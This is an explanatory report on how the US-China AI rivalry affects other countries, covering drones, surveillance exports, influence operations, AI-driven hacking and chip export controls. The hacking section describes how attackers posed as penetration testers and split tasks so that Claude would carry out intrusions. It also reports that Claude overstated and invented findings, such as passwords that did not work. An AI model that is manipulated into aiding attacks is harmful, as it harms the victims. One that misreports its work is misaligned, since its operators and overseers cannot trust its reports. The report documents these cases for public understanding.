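Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest evidence against their argument is that none of the dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts led to direct war between the superpowers. They reply that the danger was real but governments managed it, partly because leaders had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other. AI could weaken these protections.

Some of their evidence for that reply is weak. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but these were mostly technical errors and show little about proxy wars. They also cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power tried to protect an ally from attack. The attempt failed in 41% of them, but many of the cases predate nuclear weapons.

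The Cold War record is also too short to rule out a small risk that a proxy conflict will become a superpower war. Suppose there were 36 proxy conflicts, each with a 2% chance of doing so. The chance of seeing no superpower war would still be about 48%. With a 10% chance each, it would be about 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk as large as 10% per conflict, but poor evidence against the 0.5% risk that the illustrative numbers above give for each conflict in which great powers back opposing sides.

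The Korean War began in 1950 as a war between two Korean governments, but within months American and Chinese troops were fighting each other, and they continued until 1953. Kempkey and colleagues count Korea as the closest call to a direct war between the superpowers, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not openly go to war, but today's rivals are the United States and China, which did fight there. A repeat is less likely now that China has nuclear weapons, which it lacked then, but Korea shows that a local war can draw both countries in.

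Proxies can also lower the risk, because outside powers often support local forces to avoid fighting each other. Russia worked through separatists in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the war became far more dangerous for Europe when Russia sent in its own army in 2022. If cheap drones let great powers help their friends without sending soldiers, those powers might get involved more often but with fewer troops at risk. Uncrewed ships and aircraft pose a similar problem, since each incident may be less dangerous but there may be more of them.

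### Could cheap drones protect small states?

A small country facing a larger one usually has fewer soldiers, ships and aircraft. Cheap drones could reduce this disadvantage, and software could reduce it further because a small country is also short of trained pilots. If terminal guidance raised hit rates as much as Bondar estimated for Ukraine, the same drone budget would produce about five times as many hits.

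The attacker can buy the same software and probably more drones, but it also has to move its forces. An invasion fleet must cross open water when and where the defender can watch it, whereas the defender can hide small launch teams along a coast. China would need to find Taiwan's teams before they hit enough ships to stop the landing.

Missiles and drones have helped Ukraine resist a stronger Russian military. Although Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, it attacked Russian warships in the Black Sea with missiles and explosive drone boats. By late 2023 Russia had moved many of its most valuable ships away from Crimea, and Ukraine then reopened a shipping route for its grain exports. On land, drones have caused very heavy losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles, which Kempkey and colleagues cite as a sign that the new technology may favour defenders.

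This evidence is mostly about cheap weapons rather than autonomous ones, though, because people steered the drone boats by satellite link and the missiles did much of the damage. Autonomy has helped Ukrainian drones over the last few hundred metres to their targets, but no small state has yet relied on fully autonomous weapons to stop an invasion.

In the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, by contrast, drones helped the richer side attack. Azerbaijan, which had about three times Armenia's military budget, used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy tanks, artillery and air defences, and recaptured much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. Armenia's air defences dated largely from the Soviet era and coped badly with small drones, so the result might have been different against better defences.

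A 2026 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, suggests that cheaper and better uncrewed weapons would make quantity more valuable and so favour industrial powers that can produce on a large scale. China is the strongest of these in drone production. A small state benefits only if it has stored enough drones before the fighting starts or can keep getting them afterwards.

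Taiwan would find this difficult. Its drone makers still struggle to replace Chinese parts in several areas, and Kessler thinks they will probably need to keep using Western software. Taiwan also has few places to test drones and strict rules on flying them. An American defence executive told Kessler that the island would do better selling parts to foreign drone makers than selling finished drones, although exporting parts would not directly give Taiwan's army a large stockpile of drones.

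In Focus Taiwan's *U.S. congressman backs Taiwan drone partnership to deter China* (2026), Republican congressman Michael McCaul says joint production could create a "hornet's nest" that would deter Beijing. Ukraine's drone operators, however, have had American satellite images to help them find targets. If the United States stayed out of a war, Taiwan might have drones but lack the information to aim them. Many analysts, including some at RAND and CSIS, think Taiwan could not defeat a blockade or an invasion without American help. Kessler therefore judges Taiwan's drones by whether they would help it fight alongside American forces. A large stock of cheap drones would meet that standard even if many of the parts came from abroad.

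## How do surveillance, influence campaigns and hacking reach civilians elsewhere?

Surveillance systems, covert propaganda and hacking already reach people in countries at peace. American and Chinese companies sell policing technology abroad, and both governments have used fake accounts to sway foreign publics. Hackers working for the Chinese government have used an American AI model to attack companies and government agencies in several countries. But Russia, Iran, private firms and criminals do similar things, so much of the harm would exist even if the United States and China were on good terms.

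### What governments buy

A policing platform links street cameras to software and a control room. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, compares it with those of people on a wanted list and alerts an officer when two are close enough. Many platforms also read number plates and search phone or identity records, so police can trace where someone went and whom they met. If a city's cameras scan a million faces a day and wrongly match one in 1,000, the police receive 1,000 false alerts a day about ordinary people.

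*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of the trade in surveillance AI. The count combines deals from the sources behind a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment with others found on company websites and in news stories, and a person checked each one. It includes 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together the two countries made only 28% of the sales.

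The table shows the average number of deals per importing country, for the 100 largest economies.

| Deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more AI surveillance technology, partly because they are richer. Feldstein's report had already found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, according to *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021). The two groups differ more in their suppliers. China made about 26% of the sales to weak democracies and autocracies, but 9% of the sales to mature democracies.

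That difference might only reflect China's trade in general, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots. China sells those goods about equally to both groups. Relative to those goods, weak democracies and autocracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. American exports showed no such difference, and Chinese aid did not explain the one in China's exports.

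The count relies on what companies announce, and an announced deal may never become a working system. American firms might keep quiet about sales to autocrats, although the results barely change when the economists leave out the United States. The economists also define surveillance broadly, including Bosch's security equipment for a bridge and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police seize drug traffickers' assets.

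American companies have also sold to China. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American firms, including IBM, had helped build the country's police surveillance over many years.

### Do the exports cause repression?

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests the unrest prompted the buying. These governments did not buy more of China's other advanced goods in the same years, and mature democracies were not more likely to buy surveillance AI when they had more unrest. The measure of unrest is crude, though, because it counts reported threats and demands as well as protests.

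Elections in the importing countries also became less fair around the time of these purchases. This is weaker evidence that the technology caused repression, since a government frightened by protests may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, whether or not the cameras help it do so.

Better evidence that facial-recognition AI helps suppress unrest comes from inside China. An earlier study by the same four economists found that fine weather, which brings out protesters, led to less unrest in places where the police had bought more of this technology than in places where they had bought less. A separate study by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter linked Huawei's projects abroad to more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies.

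In November 2020, protests broke out in Uganda after police arrested the presidential candidate Bobi Wine, and security forces killed dozens of people. The government then used Huawei's facial recognition against dissenters, according to a news report summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Ugandan groups called for a ban, to little effect. In Germany, where police in the state of Hesse used Palantir software to analyse data, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that the law allowing this was too broad.

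So the exports mostly follow demand for repression, and they probably make repression more effective where no court or parliament can object. Foreign suppliers may also make a system harder to challenge. In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, Guilherme Schneider imagines a Latin American government that buys cameras and policing software on credit. When citizens ask about false matches, officials reply that the code is a trade secret, and dropping the system would put the financing and technical support at risk. He gives no data, but the scenario applies to American and Chinese vendors alike.

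The military rivalry probably explains little of this trade. Chinese firms became good at facial recognition because Chinese police bought it and gave them data to train on, and firms that won such contracts became more likely to export. Beijing also subsidises AI companies because it wants to lead the world in AI, partly to compete with the United States. If Chinese firms stopped exporting, many buyers could turn to companies in the other 35 exporting countries.

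Some governments may not need a foreign vendor to build surveillance systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude in place of an engineering team to build an interception system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It records calls and texts, identifies people by voice and writes a file on any phone number. The consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not stop the system because it runs on local computers with a different model.

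### Files on people abroad

Chinese security offices have also used AI to watch people in other countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but it found several groups there using Claude for this work between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, Tibetan exiles and leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, which has long supported the island's independence. Each file had a section for anything that might give officials leverage over the person. Anthropic says a unit that once needed several teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

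In another case, a local state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A third group, which Anthropic thinks may have been a contractor, tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Its operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The group targeted people who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude refused some of these groups' requests and carried out others.

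Anthropic could see what the operators typed but not what they did with the results, and it reports no arrest or attack that followed. The operators' work continues a campaign against exiles and religious minorities that began long before the AI rivalry. AI mainly makes the campaign cheaper, which could let officials watch people they once considered too unimportant.

### The vaccine campaign

The clearest influence campaign to come out of the military rivalry was American, and it ran before chatbots were widely available. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines from spring 2020 to mid-2021 to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine. At least 300 fake Twitter accounts posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines, often with a Tagalog slogan that blamed China for the virus. The Pentagon was responding to Chinese claims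 that Americans had brought the virus to Wuhan, and was trying to counter the goodwill Beijing was winning with its vaccine. Reuters later reported that the Pentagon had admitted missteps to Philippine officials.

Nobody has measured how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the campaign. By June 2021 only about 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but vaccines were scarce, and an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust. The campaign could have caused deaths even if it changed few minds, because China's vaccine was the main one Filipinos could get in 2021.

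Other American campaigns of the period seem to have reached few people. In 2022 Stanford University and the research company Graphika studied a network of pro-Western fake accounts, which Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. The network's tweets received an average of about half a like each.

### Chinese campaigns in Asia

Taiwan is Beijing's main target. Taiwan's National Security Bureau said it had found more than 45,000 fake accounts and about 2.3 million misleading messages in 2025. Those figures don't measure how many people read or believed the campaigns' messages, and Taiwan's government has an interest in stressing the threat from China.

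Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, described by Vanderbilt University researchers in August 2025, suggest how AI could make influence campaigns more precise. GoLaxy's software collects social media posts, builds profiles of users and writes messages tailored to them. The researchers said the company had worked on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election, which GoLaxy denied. The documents show what the company offered, which may be more than it could deliver.

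Reuters reported in October 2025 that China's embassy in the Philippines had paid a Manila marketing firm whose fake accounts praised China and attacked the Philippine alliance with the United States. Nothing in that reporting suggests that the campaign needed AI. In April 2024, a synthetic audio recording also appeared in the Philippines in which President Marcos seemed to order his forces to act against China, and his office said it was fake.

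Japan's case shows that an influence campaign may go ahead even if one company's AI model refuses to help. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI found related posts online, but few people had engaged with them.

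### Why most campaigns reach few people

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, none of them run from China or the United States. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which goes from one, for material that stays within a single online community, to six.

A French advertising agency ran the largest commercial operation, using Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles. The agency took different sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Hardly any real readers responded, and Anthropic rated the operation at two.

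Anthropic also gave a rating of two to a platform run by a Turkish company and aimed at Malaysian elections. The platform had about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census data and millions of voter records to pick out arguments about race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies. Its fake news site republished stories from Chinese and Russian state media with their origin removed. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official, but its operators could order artificial views and once asked for a million for the prime minister, so the figure is weak evidence of how many Malaysians saw anything.

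In the operation with the highest rating, four, a Russian working in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by the Wagner mercenary group, and to score its staff's articles for loyalty. AI made the writing easier, but the station already had listeners. Most of the other operations produced plenty of text without having an audience for it.

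Anthropic often catches operations while they are still being built, so its sample probably includes many that never had time to grow. It also sees only its own customers. But OpenAI, which has published similar reports since 2024, has also found that these campaigns generally did not get more engagement by using AI.

### How well AI persuades

People who do read AI propaganda are often persuaded by it. Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an experiment in 2024 with 8,221 Americans. Among those who read no articles, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read real foreign propaganda and 43.5% of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

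Conversations with chatbots may persuade people more than articles do. In experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical election advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

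The people in the GPT-3 experiment had agreed to take part and paid attention, unlike most targets of fake accounts. The post that Anthropic could trace most exactly, on the Telegram channel of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova, had about 2,000 views. If it had been as persuasive as GPT-3 was in the experiment, it would have changed the minds of about 380 people in a country of some 2.4 million. Even that estimate is probably too high, because many of the channel's followers must already have agreed with the post.

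Fake accounts have to find an audience, but a chatbot could influence the millions of people who already use it. DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and because they are open-weight, companies abroad can build them into their own products. An American company could also slant its chatbot's answers at its government's request. Nobody has measured how much such answers change opinion in outside countries, but the experiments on persuasion through conversation are more relevant to chatbots than to fake accounts.

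The rivalry between the two armed forces clearly caused the vaccine campaign, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan motivates much of its propaganda there. The French and Turkish companies would have sold their services anyway, since their customers were mostly contesting elections or fighting local enemies.

### Hacking with AI agents

The first documented case of a state group using AI to carry out most of a hacking campaign was in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

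The operators picked a target and told Claude that they worked for a security company testing the target's defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data by value, and a person decided what to take.

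Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20%, the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks. But only a handful of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check all its results.

The table adds three later campaigns. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the first two. TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* describes the third. Its author is an executive of the security company Dream, which benefits if governments worry about such attacks.

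| Attackers | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, with no confirmed link to the state | About 50 organisations, including governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia | Student data from an education company, and citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency |
| Russian spies, probably the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight bodies, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
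| Unnamed, found by Dream in July 2026 | Government bodies in Asia | 85 employee accounts in about four days |

Civilians in countries outside the US-China rivalry lost personal data in the first two campaigns, and the North African records will remain useful to spies and fraudsters for years. The campaigns' links to the rivalry vary, though. The Russians mostly wanted information about Ukraine and its drones. The Changsha group included two undergraduates, one of them looking for a job in offensive hacking, and did its most hands-on work against victims inside China.

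Criminals and lone activists use the same methods. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, mostly European political parties, media and think tanks. This success rate seems higher than the Chinese state group's, though the activist's targets were probably easier and the AI models were newer. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

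No comparable evidence exists about American agencies. They certainly spy on other countries, but Anthropic's reports cover people who broke its rules, so a government's authorised use would not appear in them.

### A hardened network for $168

The models have since improved a great deal. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

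GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In April 2026, the comparable achievement was beating a small, weakly defended network.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

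But Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A poor country's health ministry may have no team watching its network at night, so the test's lack of defenders matters less when judging the risk to that ministry than the risk to a large bank.

The safeguards protect outside countries only while the strongest models are controlled by companies that enforce them. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap, but warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in hacking ability. If they do, anyone could have a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra within about ten months of Astra's release and could remove the model's safeguards.

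### Who gets the defensive tools

An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the owner fix them, so it matters who gets the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners so that they could repair their software. *Futile to resist*, an opinion article in Mint, names Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as partners, all of them American. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May and later pledged $1 billion to widen access to its tools and training. The article warns that such programmes could exclude small companies and public bodies with tight budgets.

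OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the company has given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and that Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. European reviewers used frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The announcement is about Europe, so it does not show which countries OpenAI has left out.

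People in countries without access still benefit when others fix software they also use. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers, which are common in poorer countries, and the manufacturer released fixes for everyone. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and some criminals now race to use such flaws before owners install the fix. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours. An office that updates its routers once a month would give attackers several weeks to use them.

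If only one government uses a piece of software, such as a tax system written for a single ministry, nobody else will repair it. An attacker with a strong AI model can search that software for flaws, while the ministry may have neither such a model nor the staff to act on its findings. Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, therefore treats access to frontier AI and institutional capacity as connected questions. OpenAI's $1 billion would improve access sooner than capacity, because a trained security team takes years to build.

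The rivalry affects who is allowed to have these tools more directly than it affects who attacks. In June 2026 security leaders called for an end to export controls on Anthropic's Mythos-class models, arguing that limited access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Controls meant to keep a model from hostile hackers can also keep it from a hospital network in a friendly or neutral country. Some of this inequality would have existed without the controls, because Anthropic had its own commercial and safety reasons to release Mythos slowly. Without the US-China rivalry, criminals would still attack poorly defended countries, but those countries might find it easier to buy the best protection.

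## What does the contest over chips and alliances cost the countries in between?

Washington also controls who may use AI chips, and these controls affect far more countries than the dispute over Mythos does. They began in October 2022 with limits on sales to China. Since 19 November 2026 they have also limited which customers a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil can rent computing power to. China controls rare earths and AI technology, and each power has founded a group of friendly states. Several countries in between have gained a great deal of investment from the contest and are now learning what that investment depends on.

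### Why a chip counts as a military good

The processors that train chatbots can also train software to find warships in satellite images, as the Chinese company Chang Guang did with 16 Nvidia chips. US law calls such goods "dual-use", and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy them. In October 2022 BIS said its new controls would restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and abuse human rights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). In 2024 BIS described advanced chips as "critical for military advantage".

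The PLA's search for Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese officers agree. But a seller cannot tell from an order how the buyer will use the chips, and a Chinese company could pass chips or finished models to the PLA. The United States has therefore restricted sales to Chinese companies in general, although most of them want the chips for shopping, video and chatbot services.

It has not applied this reasoning consistently. Under a January 2026 policy set out in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), Chinese companies can apply to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip a generation behind the best. One condition, that the sale must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, has nothing to do with the PLA.

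American export controls affect other countries because a foreign company may need an American licence to sell something it made abroad with American software or equipment. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending Huawei some $72 million of sensors and automotive software without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that such sensors go into phones and cars.

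In August 2025 BIS also withdrew a privilege that had let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence. They included Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest companies in South Korea, a US ally. BIS said it intended to license what the factories need to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades.

### What a data centre must now do

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. It sent its data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia and got back a trained model, while the chips stayed in a country where they were legal. BIS had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2026 the agency confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to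 receive the chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This did not settle the question of renting.

The rule that BIS released on 16 November closes most of the gap. It applies to any data centre in the world that gives more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. This measure is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do, in trillions per second, multiplied by their length in bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 of these chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

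This limit is low. With their servers and cooling, 750 H100s need a little over one megawatt, so a 100-megawatt centre would reach the limit by giving Chinese customers about 1% of its power. The new rule repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect. WilmerHale notes that the earlier rule would have let companies ship more than twice as much without a licence.

The operator first has to find out who owns or controls its customers, and keep records that it can show to its chip suppliers. If it cannot or will not, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the supplier must assume that a forbidden use is planned. The operator also has to check whom its customers are working for, because a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts towards the limit. Separate sites that work as a single pool are counted together,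 so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two buildings.

An operator already above the limit has until about 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if it wants to keep its Chinese customers. BIS will decide case by case. The rule also covers chips that arrived legally years ago. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using installed chips for restricted customers. The main exception, which requires a report to BIS, is for systems that only rank or suggest content or products, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok.

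A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS chose these five because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies based in the United States are exempt from this part if their suppliers file monthly reports. Google can therefore equip a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor much as before, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

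The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control this kind of renting. Congress has not passed it, so WilmerHale doubts that the agency has the authority for everything in the rule. But a company that needs BIS's permission to buy Nvidia chips has good reason not to sue, and Malaysia has already promised to comply.

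### Malaysia's boom

VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026) reports that Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion (about $96 billion) of data centre investment since 2021. Only 55 of the 117 approved centres are operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Johor had almost no data centre capacity in 2020 but about 80% of the national total by 2024.

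*Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, an economic research office that serves Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, attributes the boom partly to cheap electricity, plentiful water and neighbouring Singapore's halt on approving large data centres between 2019 and 2022. The split between the United States and China also made Malaysia attractive as a neutral place where both could build. The rivalry therefore caused some of the boom, but not all of it.

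The boom has created few permanent jobs. The digital ministry expects 27 projects worth RM226 billion to create 4,053 jobs, or one for about every $14 million invested, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). AMRO gives a lower figure per centre, with 30 to 50 permanent jobs in most. At that rate, all 117 centres would employ between 3,500 and 5,900 people in a country with about 17 million workers. Construction provides more jobs, and companies won a record RM18.2 billion of data centre construction contracts in 2026.

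The Star's *Data centres generate wider economic spillovers* (2026) quotes Zafrul Abdul Aziz, chairman of Malaysia's investment agency, comparing a data centre to a highway that brings other businesses with it. AMRO's estimates only partly support him. Malaysian companies and workers get about 30% of the value created when a centre is built, because most of the equipment comes from abroad, but about 70% of the value of running it, mostly through rent and utility bills. For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Koen and Ohnuma (2026) credit data centres with supporting Malaysia's strong 5.2% growth in 2025, but find that the centres create few jobs and strain electricity and water supplies in some areas.

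#### Power and water

Malaysia's 117 approved data centres could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). That is more than the 22,500 megawatts the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. The ministry expects data centres to account for 11% of demand in 2027 and 21% in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. The 2050 share is about 10,500 megawatts, less than half of what the approved centres could draw. In another official projection, data centres use 31% of the country's electricity by 2035. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the share would have to fall by a third between 2035 and 2050.

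Malaysia's state utility, TNB, is spending RM43 billion to strengthen the grid for data centres, according to The Rakyat Post's *Malaysia Is Spending RM43 Billion To Keep The Lights On* (2026). If ordinary customers paid for all of it, the cost would exceed RM1,200 per resident. The government wants to prevent this by creating a separate electricity market for large users, and a 2025 price change was already likely to raise data centres' bills by 10 to 14%. Household bills have also risen recently, but officials blame haze and weather, and nobody has shown that data centres are responsible.

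A 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200, according to central bank research cited in LINKS's *Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026), an article by an official of the Socialist Party of Malaysia. AMRO expects Malaysia to have 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts of data centres by 2029. At the central bank's rate, they would use as much water as 130,000 to 180,000 households. Centres that cool their servers with treated wastewater, as one Chinese operator in Johor does, would use much less drinking water.

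Malaysia's first protests against a data centre took place in Johor, over dust, construction and water. In Selangor, the richest state, residents' complaints about noise, heat and traffic led to the suspension of a project in Kota Damansara. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Johor banned the two types of centre that use the most water, which can need 50 million litres a day, and that Selangor requires 30% local content. These disputes resemble ones in Ireland and the Netherlands, so they stem mostly from data centres rather than from the US-China rivalry.

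### What the rule puts at risk

The cost of the rivalry is clearer in the case of Chinese customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Others say ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor alone. The two estimates conflict, because Johor has most of the country's capacity. The government has no better figure because it never required data centres to say who their customers were, and companies that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines.

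The exposure is probably smaller than either estimate suggests, because much of the Chinese work does not need advanced chips. A person familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said that TikTok accounts for less than 40% of its bookings and uses ordinary processors there.

The effect has appeared sooner in financing than in the data centres themselves. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus put their stock market listings on hold, and AirTrunk, another operator, postponed a plan to raise $1.5 billion. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had paused new loans and expected three to six months of uncertainty. A former project manager based in Shanghai thinks that up to half of the future capacity that customers in Southeast Asia have signed for may never be built, though Johor's investment official does not expect widespread cancellations.

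The damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole looks small. In the worst case that the Malaysian bank CIMB considered, data centres stop work for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Growth in 2027 would then be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Koen and Ohnuma forecast growth of 5.0% for that year, so it would fall to about 4.8%. If half of the 55 operating centres closed for good, AMRO's rate implies a loss of about 800 to 1,400 permanent jobs. Malaysia has less to lose because the boom created few jobs and most of the equipment was imported.

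The larger risk may be to the electricity system. Developers have secured 12,300 megawatts of supply, some of them for Chinese clients who may not come. In October the government said data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it. If it cannot make them pay, TNB will have too few customers to cover the cost of its new grid.

Malaysia has also lost some control over its own policy. On 24 November Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related entities, over the risk that they were diverting advanced chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia told its data centres not to serve any of the seven, although its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said a few days earlier that he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports. He also plans a law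 that would make data centres declare their chips, but only those under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The law would in effect help enforce an American rule.

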